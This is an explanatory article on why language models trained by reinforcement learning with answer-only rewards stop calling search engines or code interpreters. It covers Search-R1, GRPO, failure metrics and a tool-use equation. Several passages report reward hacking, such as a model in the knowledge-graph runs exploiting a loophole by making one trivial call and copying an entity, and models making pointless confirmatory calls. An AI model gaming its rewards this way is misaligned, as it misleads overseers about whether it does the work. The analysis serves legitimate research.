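# Tool avoidance in language models trained with answer-only rewards

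## How models learn to use tools from final answers alone

A language model working on a question can call tools such as a search engine, which returns passages of text, or a code interpreter, which returns the output of a program. The model reads the result before it continues writing. Since early 2025, many research groups have taught models to use tools by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. A common score is an answer-only reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct, apart from a small term for format in some versions.

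Under an answer-only reward, some models learn to search more. Others call their tools less and less as training goes on, although their answers remain well-formed. This learned decline in tool use is called tool avoidance. These models answer instead from parametric memory, which is whatever they can state from their trained weights (their parameters) without looking anything up. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), a study of factual recall, also distinguishes parametric knowledge from retrieved text.

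### One attempt, from question to score

Much of the later work modifies a single recipe, which Jin, Zeng and colleagues described in *Search-R1* in March 2025. They connected open Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to a search engine that returned three passages per query from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The training questions came from two public datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, including the reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer.

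In the prompt, Jin and colleagues tell the model to reason first, and they explain how to search. They also allow it to answer without searching: "If you find no further external knowledge needed, you can directly provide the answer". They deliberately neither required nor recommended a search because they wanted to observe what the model would learn by itself.

One rollout published by Jin and colleagues begins with a question about the city and state where the singer behind a women's fragrance named Curious was born. The trained 7-billion-parameter model writes that it needs to find this out, then writes the query "Curious fragrance information" between two search tags. At the closing tag, the program around the model stops the model's output, sends the query to the search engine and adds the returned passages to the text inside their own tags. The first passage names Britney Spears. The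 model reasons again, searches for her birthplace and gets a passage that gives McComb, Mississippi. It then searches for the location of McComb, although the second search had already supplied the state; Jin and colleagues interpret this as self-checking. Finally, it writes "McComb, Mississippi" between answer tags, which ends the rollout. The rollout would also have ended if the model had reached the cap of four actions.

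The program scores the rollout only at this point, by comparing the text between the answer tags with the reference answer. The score is 1 if the two match word for word and 0 otherwise, so "McComb" alone would have scored 0. The three searches in the successful rollout added nothing to its score. For comparison, Jin and colleagues print the output of a model they trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine. It named Beyoncé as the singer and gave "Houston" as the answer, which also scores 0.

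Before the score can change the model, training has to separate the text the model wrote from the text the search engine supplied. Training works on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and makes each one more or less likely in its context. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) explains that training on the retrieved passages too would teach the model to predict encyclopedia text it did not write. The remedy is a mask that marks each token the model wrote with a 1 and each retrieved token with a 0. Only tokens marked 1 count in the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so the model still reads the passages but is not trained to reproduce them.

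The mask improves accuracy considerably. The 7-billion-parameter base model of Jin and colleagues reached an average exact match of 0.431 over seven question sets with the mask and 0.343 without it. The smaller model reached 0.303 with the mask and 0.262 without it.

### From a score to a change in the model

A score of 1 means little until there is something to compare it with. On an easy question it is what one would expect, and on a hard one it is a rare success that training should reinforce strongly. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets the comparison by sampling several rollouts for the same question. Each rollout's advantage, the signed number that says how strongly training makes its tokens more or less likely, is

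Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is the score of rollout i, μ is the mean score of the group and σ is the group's standard deviation. Every token that the model wrote in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the reasoning, to a query or to the answer.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the fragrance question, with these invented results:

| Rollout | What the model did | Score | Advantage |
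|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched twice, answered "McComb, Mississippi" | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Answered "McComb, Mississippi" from memory | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Searched once, answered "Kentwood, Louisiana" | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Answered "Houston, Texas" from memory | 0 | −1 |

The four scores have a mean of 0.5 and a population standard deviation of 0.5. A correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and a wrong one gets −1. If only the first rollout had been correct, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct rollout would get an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

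When all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Jayadas and colleagues stress that this includes four failures, because a weak model graded by a strict test such as exact match gets many groups in which every score is zero. The method also has two terms that keep each update small. One clips the update once a token's probability has moved beyond a set range in a single round, and the other penalises drift from a frozen reference copy of the model.

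Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), uses a second network to predict the future reward at each token and takes those predictions as its point of comparison. The advantages it computes can therefore differ between tokens in the same rollout, but it requires training a second network that is typically about as large as the model.

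### Why a remembered answer earns full marks

The first two rows of the table hold the problem that the rest of this subject turns on. One rollout found the answer and the other recalled it, or guessed it, and both received +1. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, a survey, write the answer-only reward in a form that makes the reason plain:

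R(q, τ) = g(ŷ(τ), y)

Here q is the question, τ the whole rollout, ŷ(τ) the final answer taken from it, y the reference answer and g a test such as exact match. The reward depends on the rollout only through its final answer, so two rollouts that end in the same answer get the same reward, whatever happened before.

*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often this happens in real training by using a defect in the standard Wikipedia copy, which lacks some of the articles that annotators had marked as evidence. Marked evidence was missing for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions, yet a model trained with the Search-R1 recipe answered 1,697 of those 3,321 correctly at least once. On 831 of the 1,697, every rollout in the group was correct, so no update followed. On the other 866, roughly a tenth of the training set, some rollouts succeeded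 and others failed, so the model was updated. Zhao and colleagues suspect that these updates largely rewarded lucky or remembered answers. The model may have found some of the 1,697 answers in unmarked articles, but it would take many such articles to account for all of them.

*Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a correct answer as supported if its text appeared in something the model retrieved during the rollout. Search-R1 training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on all seven question sets, but the supported share of correct answers fell on two of them, from 88.3% to 71.8% on MuSiQue and from 84.0% to 42.9% on Bamboogle. Accuracy can therefore rise while support falls, though support did not fall overall (the average across the seven sets was 75.0% before training and 76.9% after) and Bamboogle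 has only 125 questions. Tool use can also differ between models with similar accuracy. In *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three versions of one model finished with similar scores but very different tool use.

The reward for a correct answer is the same whether the model recalls it or searches for it. Searching carries no penalty, and a search that turns a wrong answer into a right one earns the full point. Training therefore strengthens whichever method happens to produce correct answers.

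### The same choice with a code interpreter

The same loop works with tools other than search. *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) trained models from the Qwen2.5-Math family on 28,740 competition problems with a Python interpreter as the tool. The model writes reasoning and then a block of code. When the block closes, generation pauses, an isolated environment runs the code, and the output goes back into the text. If the code fails, the model gets the last line of the error message. The mask covers the interpreter's output just as it covers retrieved passages. By default, the model gets one call per rollout and must then finish in plain text.

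A correct answer received a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1. Under GRPO, this is equivalent to using 1 and 0, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. The model was prompted to write programs alongside its reasoning, but the default reward did not depend on whether it did, so a correct answer reached by doing all the algebra in words also received +1.

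A model that skips the code interpreter can still work the problem out in text, where a reader can follow the steps, whereas a model that skips a search has to rely on a fact it already holds. Giving up the interpreter may therefore be sensible on problems that the model handles well in text. In the ToRL runs, however, the share of responses that contained code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 training steps.

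### The Search-R1 recipe as a baseline

Search-R1 reports no tool avoidance during training either. Its 7-billion-parameter base model learned to make more search calls as training went on. The trained model's average exact match was 0.431, compared with 0.304 for retrieving once and then answering, without training, and 0.276 for reinforcement learning without search. Those results used PPO. GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed in long runs.

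The recipe has lasted because it needs only questions with known answers, a search engine and a string comparison. Zhao and colleagues call it the most widely adopted baseline of its kind. When they compared it with three methods that assign credit to individual steps, it had the best average in three of five combinations of model and tool-call format. *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, published in October 2026, reuses the recipe's prompt almost word for word, including the permission to answer directly.

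Other studies keep the same training loop but change one part. Jayadas and colleagues varied only the reward for a model of 0.8 billion parameters. They found that rewarding exact matches worked less well than giving partial credit for overlapping words, even when they evaluated the model on exact match. Many groups first train the model on demonstrations of tool use, a supervised stage called a cold start.

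### What a model loses when it stops searching

A model that answers from memory does badly on facts that its training text lacked or hardly mentioned. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) draws questions from changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. Without search, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered 11.7% of questions correctly on facts from late 2021 and 2.8% on facts from mid-2025. A Search-R1 model of the same size answered 21.0% correctly on the recent facts. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) found the same weakness in a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. On facts that had changed after its training data ended, the model's accuracy was 23.3% without search. With search, its accuracy was 93.5%, excluding questions it declined to answer.

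Rare facts cause similar problems. On PopQA, a set of questions about less-discussed subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model of Jin and colleagues scored 0.202 after reinforcement learning without search and 0.457 after Search-R1 training. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* that specialised information can be missing from a model's memory altogether. A company's private files are one example. Even a correct answer from memory is less useful to the person who asked, because it comes with no retrieved passage to check it against.

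## How falling tool use shows in training runs

The first sign that a model is giving up its tools is usually a drop in the average number of calls per rollout during training. This drop can have at least three causes. In tool avoidance, fewer rollouts contain a call, while the answers stay well-formed and accuracy often holds. A model can also keep using its tool but make only one call per rollout, to check an answer it has already worked out. In a training breakdown, the model stops producing valid output of any kind, including valid tool calls.

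A model that avoids its tool still works, and may even do better without the tool. After a training breakdown, however, the model is useless, and the engineers have to go back to an earlier saved copy or change the training method.

### What a call count leaves out

The average number of calls per rollout is the tool-use rate (the share of rollouts with at least one call) multiplied by call depth (the average number of calls in those rollouts). Hu and colleagues report both for a 7-billion-parameter model that can zoom into images and run Python code. They first trained one version on demonstrations with four or more calls each, then applied reinforcement learning with an answer-only reward. Before reinforcement learning, this version used a tool on 50.6% of test questions and made 5.59 calls when it did, or about 2.8 calls per question. Afterwards it used a tool on 5.4% of questions and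 made 6.32 calls when it did, or about 0.34 per question. The average fell by almost nine tenths because the model used tools on far fewer questions, even though call depth rose.

Neither number shows whether the calls work. Measuring that requires execution success, the share of calls that run without an error, and format validity, the share of rollouts whose tags open and close where the program expects them. Format problems can also distort the call count, as Sun and Kazakov (2026) found in *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions by looking up facts in Freebase, a knowledge graph (a database of entities and the relations between them). Under one of their rewards, the model reached 32.2% exact match at step 100. By step 150 it was writing its search tags inside its reasoning section,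 and by step 200 the program could no longer read the calls. A count of valid calls would make it look as if the model had stopped searching, when it was still writing search requests in the wrong place.

The last measure is accuracy with tools on and off. After reinforcement learning, the model that Hu and colleagues had trained on many-call demonstrations scored 66.2% with tools and 68.9% without them. The model used a tool on only about one question in twenty, so a gap this large suggests that the few remaining calls lowered its accuracy. A version trained on single-call demonstrations used tools on 75% of questions but scored 67.7% either way, so a high tool-use rate doesn't prove that the tool helps.

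Taking the tools away from a trained model, as Hu and colleagues did, measures how much its tool calls help at test time. Comparing it instead with a second model trained without tools measures whether access to them helped during training.

Taken together, the measures separate the three patterns roughly like this:

| Measure | Tool avoidance | A single closing check | Training breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
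| Tool-use rate | Falls | Can stay high | Falls, often to zero |
| Call depth | Can hold steady or rise | Shrinks towards one | Few or no valid calls left to average |
| Execution success | Unaffected among the remaining calls | Often high, since the checks are simple | Falls |
| Format validity | High | High | Falls sharply |
| Accuracy with tools on and off | Little gap, or better with tools off | Little gap | Near zero with tools on |

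Real runs do not always fit one column. For search, it is also useful to track the share of correct answers that are supported, which Liu and colleagues measured, because it can fall while the other measures look normal.

### Fewer rollouts use a tool

Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, describe a clear case of tool avoidance. They started from Mini-o3, a 7-billion-parameter vision model that others had trained to zoom into parts of an image, and trained it further on 1,200 questions about how objects are arranged in space, with a reward that depended on the final answer. The share of rollouts that used the zoom tool fell from about 20% early in training to near 2% by step 80, while accuracy on a test of 5,250 multiple-choice questions rose to 59.2%. The same thing happened when they trained on a larger set of 6,000 examples, so the small size of the first dataset does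 not explain the drop in tool use.

A rollout with zooming is longer than one without, so if the program marks every rollout that runs out of turns as a failure, the model learns to avoid the tool for that reason alone. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues excluded rollouts that ran out of turns from the advantage calculation. They also used a version of the loss meant to reduce GRPO's preference for short responses, but tool use fell despite both measures.

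To test whether the zoom tool had helped, Kim and colleagues trained an otherwise identical model that could not zoom during training or testing. It reached 58.1%, only 1.1 points less than the model with the tool. They take the difference as a sign that early zooming helped the first model learn, even though it later stopped zooming. A gap that small is weak evidence of this, but the comparison shows that a model could do this task almost as well without the tool.

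Accuracy does not always hold when a model stops calling its tools. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) follows a system of several agents, one of which searches, on a fixed set of 1,000 questions. The searcher trained on a reward for the outcome:

| Measure | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 27.0% | 30.9% | 26.0% | 21.8% | 19.2% |
| Attempts without any search | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 100% | 100% |
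| Attempts that ended with an answer | 64.8% | 78.8% | 49.9% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

Between steps 300 and 400, the model went from searching in nearly every attempt to never searching. Almost every attempt now ended with an answer, up from half, so the model had not broken down. But the share of finished attempts that were correct fell from about 52% to about 22%, assuming that only finished attempts could score. Some of that drop may come from harder questions that the model had earlier failed to finish. The overall score also fell, so the extra answers did not make up for the lost searches.

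The search count is reliable here because the program recorded every search request, including those that returned no passages. The cause of the change is less clear, because the experiment did not vary the training choices one at a time and the trouble with finishing at step 300 may have contributed.

A low call count can also be a good sign. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model for images and text, trained by reinforcement learning to search when needed. The model searched 32.9% less than models of the same size that always retrieve, and was about 3% more accurate on average. It also answered substantially more questions correctly without searching. Accuracy figures are needed to distinguish this model from one that had merely become reluctant to search.

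### One call after the reasoning is done

Models trained with code interpreters can show a subtler pattern, which Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) call interaction collapse in *ASTER*. The model does nearly all the work in its own reasoning, then runs a trivial piece of code to confirm the result. They allowed a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model up to 50 tool calls per rollout on competition mathematics. With no demonstrations beforehand and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the model kept drifting towards minimal tool use. When they rewarded correct answers only if the model had also called the tool, use rose at first and then often fell back to shallow checks. Some runs that began with demonstrations ended the same way.

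The tool-use rate doesn't reveal pointless calls, because a rollout with one pointless call counts the same as one with twenty useful ones. Sun and Kazakov give an extreme example. One of their rewards gave credit for well-formed calls and sensible-looking steps as well as for the answer. The model trained with it made exactly one call per question, always a request for the list of relations leading out of an entity. Of the four types of call available, this was the only one that never returned an empty result. The model answered 32.5% of questions correctly, but only 1 of the 3,531 questions got a correct answer that contained anything the database had returned.

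Sun and Kazakov tested a model trained with answer-only rewards with and without access to its database. They sampled 16 attempts at each of 500 questions and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. Access lowered the model's score by 0.4 points, which is effectively no change. In the same study, access raised the scores of two models trained with other rewards by 14.2 and 11.4 points.

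When the tool is a code interpreter, it also helps to track where the code appears in a response. ToRL (Li et al.) measured the share of code written before the model stated its final answer, rather than afterward to verify it. That share rose during training, so the increase in code use did not come only from more checking.

A late check still has some value. Li and colleagues print a response in which the model solved a problem in words, ran code to verify the result, found that the two disagreed and corrected itself. Whether late checks are worth running depends on how often they turn a wrong answer into a right one. Researchers can measure this by comparing accuracy with tools on and off, but not from call depth.

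### When valid output disappears

Training with the Search-R1 recipe often looks healthy for a while before it breaks down. With a normal search engine and a limit of three searches per question, models trained with PPO tend to move towards the limit, while those trained with GRPO mostly settle at one or two searches. If training continues, the number of searches eventually crashes to zero in most runs. The model's output turns into rows of exclamation marks or a jumble of writing systems and code fragments, and no longer contains search tags. On a chart that shows only the number of searches, this collapse looks the same as a model that has stopped searching and answers from memory.

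The score can also drop later than the quality of the rollouts, so someone has to read them to notice the problem. Because only the text between the answer tags counts, a rollout full of nonsense still earns its point if it ends with a famous name that happens to be right.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, ran a small test that could easily pass for evidence of tool avoidance. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had two turns for each question from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. It was to search Wikipedia in the first turn and answer in the second, and the prompt told it to use the tool exactly once. The researchers trained it with GRPO for 300 steps under three arrangements of the reward, with these results:

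| Model | Tool execution (maximum 0.2) | Answer found by search (maximum 0.5) | Format (maximum 0.2) | Exact match (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model before training | 0.056 | 0.093 | 0.156 | 0.047 |
| Reward for the outcome only | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Search and outcome rewards merged | 0.2 | 0.372 | 0.199 | 0.335 |
| Search and outcome rewards kept apart by turn | 0.2 | 0.393 | 0.200 | 0.501 |

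With an outcome-only reward, which covered the answer and its format, tool execution and exact match both ended at 0. The format score ended at 0.04, no more than a response earns for passing one minor check, such as correct spacing inside its tags. The model was worse on every measure than before training. This run is a breakdown, because a model that answered well from memory would have kept its format and got at least some of the questions right.

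Individual rollouts from the study illustrate how the model could know an answer and still lose the point. In one, it skipped the search for a question about the creatures in the horror film *Them!*. It reasoned correctly that they were giant ants but put only "Giant" between the answer tags. In another, it named the right pianist, Oscar Peterson, but inside nested tags that the program could not use.

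The two lower rows of the table differ in how training assigns credit. Wei and colleagues rewarded a successful search with 0.2, and added 0.5 if the answer appeared in the search result. In the merged version, they added these amounts to the rewards for the final answer and gave every token in the rollout one advantage based on the total. A good search followed by a wrong answer could then come out above average, and training would reinforce the wrong answer together with the search. In the per-turn version, the two parts have separate advantages:

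A₁ = A_search + α · A_answer

A₂ = A_answer

A₁ applies to the tokens of the first turn and A₂ to those of the second. A_search compares the search rewards within the group, A_answer compares the outcome rewards, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the final result counts toward the search turn.

This change raised exact match to 0.50, from 0.33 with the merged reward, which had already restored searching. Both versions called the tool successfully every time, and their searches found the answer almost equally often (about 74% and 79%). Nearly all of the improvement must therefore have come from how the model used the passages it retrieved.

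Each additional turn multiplies the number of rollouts the method needs, and all rollouts in a group must have the same number of turns. Tool execution with this method also dropped sharply around steps 230 to 250 and then recovered, so a short dip in the curve does not necessarily mean that a run will not recover.

GRPO training with answer-only rewards does not always end this badly. Wei and colleagues tested a public Search-R1 model trained this way, and it averaged an exact-match score of 0.351 across seven question sets, although only 53% of its responses had the correct format.

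### Proposed causes of breakdown

One explanation concerns the likelihood of a response, which is the probability that the model assigns to it. Training should raise the likelihood of correct responses. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, found that under GRPO the likelihood of both correct and incorrect responses can stall or fall, an effect they call lazy likelihood displacement. In a run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the likelihood of correct responses stayed flat at first, then declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120, while the reward rose throughout. After that, the likelihood dropped steeply, the updates to the model became enormous and the run collapsed.

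Deng and colleagues attribute the decline to similarities between right and wrong rollouts. Many wrong rollouts begin with a good search, so when training makes them less likely, it also makes the similar openings of right rollouts less likely. The effect reinforces itself, because unlikely responses affect the next update more strongly. To test this, they added a penalty that applies only when the likelihood of a response falls, and only to the tokens responsible. Training stabilised, and average performance improved relative to plain GRPO by 45% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 37% for the 7-billion-parameter model. This is good evidence that falling likelihood is part of the cause.

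The share of valid searches and the length of responses stayed nearly constant before the collapse, so monitoring them gave no warning. Entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, rose slowly at first and then sharply before the collapse.

A second explanation concerns control tokens, the special markers that open a tool call or end the model's turn. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on 300 questions that take several tool calls. The model earned a positive reward only if it completed the whole interaction, including every call, so this was not a plain answer-only reward. They sorted the outputs into healthy tool calls, healthy replies in ordinary language, text polluted with stray markers, and collapsed output. In the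 1.5-billion-parameter model, fragments of tool-call markers began to appear in ordinary replies. Later, most of the probability went to a marker that opens a tool call followed immediately by the marker that ends the turn.

Hao and colleagues argue that the model could still use its tools and that the damaged markers only hid this ability, because the model held up relatively well when they tested it with a different prompt format. If they are right, zero valid calls in a collapsed run are weak evidence of what the model could do. Their other model, with 1.7 billion parameters, was less unstable.

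In Sun and Kazakov's knowledge-graph runs, the reward itself appears to be the problem. When they rewarded only the final answer, none of the 3,531 test responses had a valid format. They suggest that correct answers were too rare in early training for the model to learn anything before its output degenerated. They then tried also rewarding varied calls and calls whose results appeared in the answer. Over 250 steps, the share of questions answered correctly with an entity from the database rose from 3.8% to 9.6%, but within the next 50 steps it fell to zero. Exact match also fell, from 39.5% to zero, and calls per question dropped from three to one.

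The likely reason is a loophole. A model could satisfy the reward terms for tool use just by making one call, copying any entity from the result into its answer and stopping. Total reward was highest at step 300, when exact match was already zero. Four runs with different random seeds all collapsed in this way.

Sun and Kazakov also suspected that the collapse came from the empty list their database returns after a failed lookup. A failed Python program, by contrast, returns a message that points to the mistake. In smaller follow-up tests, however, replacing the empty lists with plain-language explanations did not prevent the collapse. Requiring two different successful calls before the retrieval reward could apply did prevent it at the usual time, in all three runs they tried. This favours the loophole as the explanation for these runs, but that explanation does not apply to the other breakdowns,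 where there was no retrieval reward to exploit.

### Runs in which tool use rises

These declines are not inevitable under an answer-only reward. In the ToRL runs, the share of responses with code doubled to 80%, and a growing share of the programs ran without errors. Code also ran successfully more often in correct responses than in incorrect ones. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3%, 14 points more than a version trained by reinforcement learning without the interpreter. The gap is only about four of the contest's 30 problems, but the model with the interpreter also scored higher on the four other test sets.

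Li and colleagues tried to get more code to run by deducting 0.5 from the reward when it failed, but performance did not improve. They suspect that the penalty encouraged very simple programs, which rarely fail but also solve little. This is a reason not to rely on execution success alone as a measure. Allowing a second tool call per problem raised the average accuracy of the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model by about 2 points, although each training step took about a fifth longer.

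*Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) reports that the share of responses containing code also rose during reinforcement learning. In one variant, it went from 86% to above 95% on AIME problems, while the model wrote fewer but more effective code blocks. Counting only code blocks would have made it look as though the model was starting to avoid its interpreter.

Tool use can also rise more than necessary. *AdaSearch* (2025) re-tested the published 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model and found that it searched on every question, including those it could have answered from memory.

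## When an answer-only reward favours skipping the tool

An answer-only reward can train one model to search on every question and another to hardly use its tools. Much of the difference depends on how often the model is right when it uses a tool and how often it is right when it doesn't. If the rollouts without a tool succeed more often, training makes tool use rarer. Hu and colleagues express this as an equation, which implies that tool use can fall even while the model is getting better at using the tool.

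### The tool-use equation

The derivation deals with a single question. The model has a fixed, finite list of possible rollouts for that question, each of which is either right (R = 1) or wrong (R = 0), and each has some chance of appearing at the start. Training moves probability between these rollouts in small steps. Each step chooses the probabilities that give the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for moving far from the current ones. As the steps become very small, the probability p of any one rollout changes at the rate

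dp/dt = (R − A) · p

where t is training time and A is the model's current accuracy on the question. If the model is right 40% of the time, a correct rollout grows at 0.6 times its own probability, and a wrong one shrinks at 0.4 times its own.

Now let I be the tool-use rate, C the accuracy of rollouts that use a tool and D the accuracy of those that don't. Adding up the equation over all the rollouts that use a tool gives

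dI/dt = I · (C − A)

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two groups, A = I·C + (1 − I)·D. Substituting this for A gives the central result:

dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D)

The factors I and 1 − I are never negative, so they affect only the speed of the change, which is slow when nearly all rollouts use the tool or nearly none do. The direction depends on the sign of C − D, so tool use falls whenever the tool currently lowers the success rate.

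The same steps give dC/dt = C(1 − C), so accuracy with the tool, C, keeps rising whether tool use rises or falls. Training removes failed tool-using rollouts, so those that remain are right more often. But tool use still falls if rollouts without the tool are more accurate.

Hu and colleagues note that their idealised update is not exactly GRPO. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar expression for GRPO itself, in a model that chooses between good and bad answers. The expected update to the number that controls this choice is p(1 − p) times the difference between the average advantages of good and bad answers. The basic rule therefore doesn't seem to depend on the simplified update.

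It does depend on treating each question separately. Suppose a model faces one easy and one hard question, with these invented figures:

| Question | Tool-use rate | Accuracy with the tool | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 95% | 90% |
| Hard | 90% | 30% | 10% |

The tool helps on both questions, so the equation predicts that tool use will rise on both. But across the two questions combined, rollouts with the tool are correct 36.5% of the time and rollouts without it 82%, because the model mostly uses the tool on the question it is likely to get wrong either way. GRPO compares a rollout only with others for the same question, so this gap doesn't affect the advantages it computes. Measuring whether a tool helps also requires comparing rollouts within each question.

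### Where tool use settles

The theorem that Hu and colleagues prove doesn't include a final tool-use rate, but one follows from the same dynamics in a few lines. Solving the equation for a single rollout shows that its probability at time t is proportional to its starting value times exp(Rt). Every correct rollout therefore grows by the same factor relative to every wrong one. In the end only the correct rollouts are left, in the proportions they had at the start. The long-run tool-use rate is the share of the initially correct rollouts that used a tool:

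I∞ = I₀C₀ / (I₀C₀ + (1 − I₀)D₀)

Take a model that starts by using its tool half the time, with 30% accuracy when it does and 50% when it doesn't. Correct rollouts with the tool make up 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 of the total, and correct rollouts without it make up 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The long-run rate is 0.15 / 0.40 = 37.5%. On the way there, the figures are:

| Training time t | Tool-use rate | Accuracy with the tool | Accuracy without it |
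|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 44.9% | 53.8% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 38.9% | 89.6% | 95.3% |
| Long run | 37.5% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy with the tool nearly triples by t = 3, yet tool use falls the whole time. Accuracy with the tool never overtakes accuracy without it, because both follow the same kind of curve and the one that starts lower stays lower. Tool use stops falling only because both accuracies approach 100%, which removes the difference between them. For a single question, the formula therefore gives a floor on tool use, which is above zero unless the tool never produced a right answer to begin with.

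### Why real runs fall further

In practice, tool use can drop well below this floor. Hu and colleagues trained a model on many-call demonstrations, and its tool-use rate later fell from 50.6% to 5.4%. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 43.5% with tools available and 63.5% without them. If its tool-free rollouts were about as accurate as the model with its tools removed, its tool-using rollouts were right about 24% of the time, and the formula gives a long-run tool-use rate of about 28%. This estimate is crude because it treats 6,431 test questions as if they were a single question, but the actual rate ended far below it. In a longer run, the rate fell from 59.8% to 12.3% after 8 updates and 0.12% after 64.

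One likely reason is that a model uses the same parameters for all questions, so it may learn a general habit instead of a separate choice for each. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse an extreme version of this, in which an idealised model has a few fixed ways of responding and chooses among them with probabilities that don't depend on the question. They prove that the probability of every way of responding goes to zero except those with the highest average reward. The gap in reward never closes in this model, because the lower-reward ways of responding can't improve as the tool-using rollouts do in the one-question model.

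Real models presumably fall between these two extremes. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a theoretical analysis of how training narrows a model's strategies, finds that a strategy's growth on one question depends on rollouts from all the training problems. Training on many questions that the model can answer without a tool could therefore reduce tool use on the few where a tool would have helped.

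Small samples make the problem worse, because the equation uses exact probabilities while GRPO samples only a handful of rollouts per question. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) studied this sampling effect for different ways of solving the same problem. If a strategy has probability π, the chance that it appears at least once in a group of K rollouts is 1 − (1 − π)^K. When π is far below 1/K, the strategy rarely appears and gets almost no reinforcement, even if it works.

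Hu and colleagues sampled a group of five rollouts for each of 512 questions per update. Their longer run reached a tool-use rate of 2.1% after 32 updates. If the rate were the same on every question, about one group in ten would contain a tool call. At a rate of 0.12%, only about three of the 512 groups would.

Chance can also change tool use when the tool makes no difference to accuracy, although the equation predicts no change in that case. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) finds that, under GRPO, random variation between batches makes the mix of equally correct strategies drift until one strategy or a small group of them dominates. Lochab and colleagues go further and argue that GRPO favours whichever correct strategy is already more common, because it appears in more rollouts. In a small simulation with three correct outputs, the model settled on one of them even when all three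 had started out equally likely. On either account, a model could lose a habit of searching, or of answering from memory, even though that habit was as accurate as the alternative.

Tool use can recover after falling to a low rate. Hu and colleagues also trained a version on demonstrations with more reasoning before each call, and its tool-use rate fell to 2.9% by update 16 but was back up to 19.1% by update 64. Under the equation, the rate can't reverse like this on a single question, but it could across many questions, for instance if the model learned late in training to solve some hard ones with the tool.

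### What happens when the search engine is broken

A deliberately broken search engine is a good test of the rule because the effect of a search on accuracy is fairly clear in advance. In one set of experiments with the Search-R1 recipe, the engine answered every query with three random, unrelated passages. These passages mislead the model, so a search lowers its chance of being right. The three 3-billion-parameter models trained this way all started at about 1.1 searches per question and reached zero within about 150 training steps.

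A count of zero could also mean that training had broken down, but that doesn't fit the result of a similar test in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). A 7-billion-parameter model that got random passages also quickly stopped searching, yet it could still answer questions. Its exact match averaged 0.241 over seven question sets, not far from the 0.276 that the original Search-R1 study reported for training without a search engine.

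An answer-only reward can also increase tool use. Jin and colleagues trained another copy of the model with BM25, an older search method that matches the words of the query and finds useful passages less often than newer methods. The model gradually searched more, apparently to make up for the poor results, and scored 0.352, compared with 0.430 with the best search method they tried. So a model can keep using a weak tool as long as the tool still helps. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports a similar increase on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle on which the tool improves accuracy. The average number of working calls per rollout rose from below one to about one during reinforcement learning.

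When a search engine returns nothing, the empty result neither helps nor misleads the model, so accuracy should be about the same with or without a search. Models trained with such an engine did not learn to stop searching. Under GRPO, the number of searches per question mostly stayed near one. Under PPO, a 3-billion-parameter base model trained on Natural Questions went from about 1.1 searches per question to about 3.2, and an instruction-tuned version peaked at 4.5 before its training broke down.

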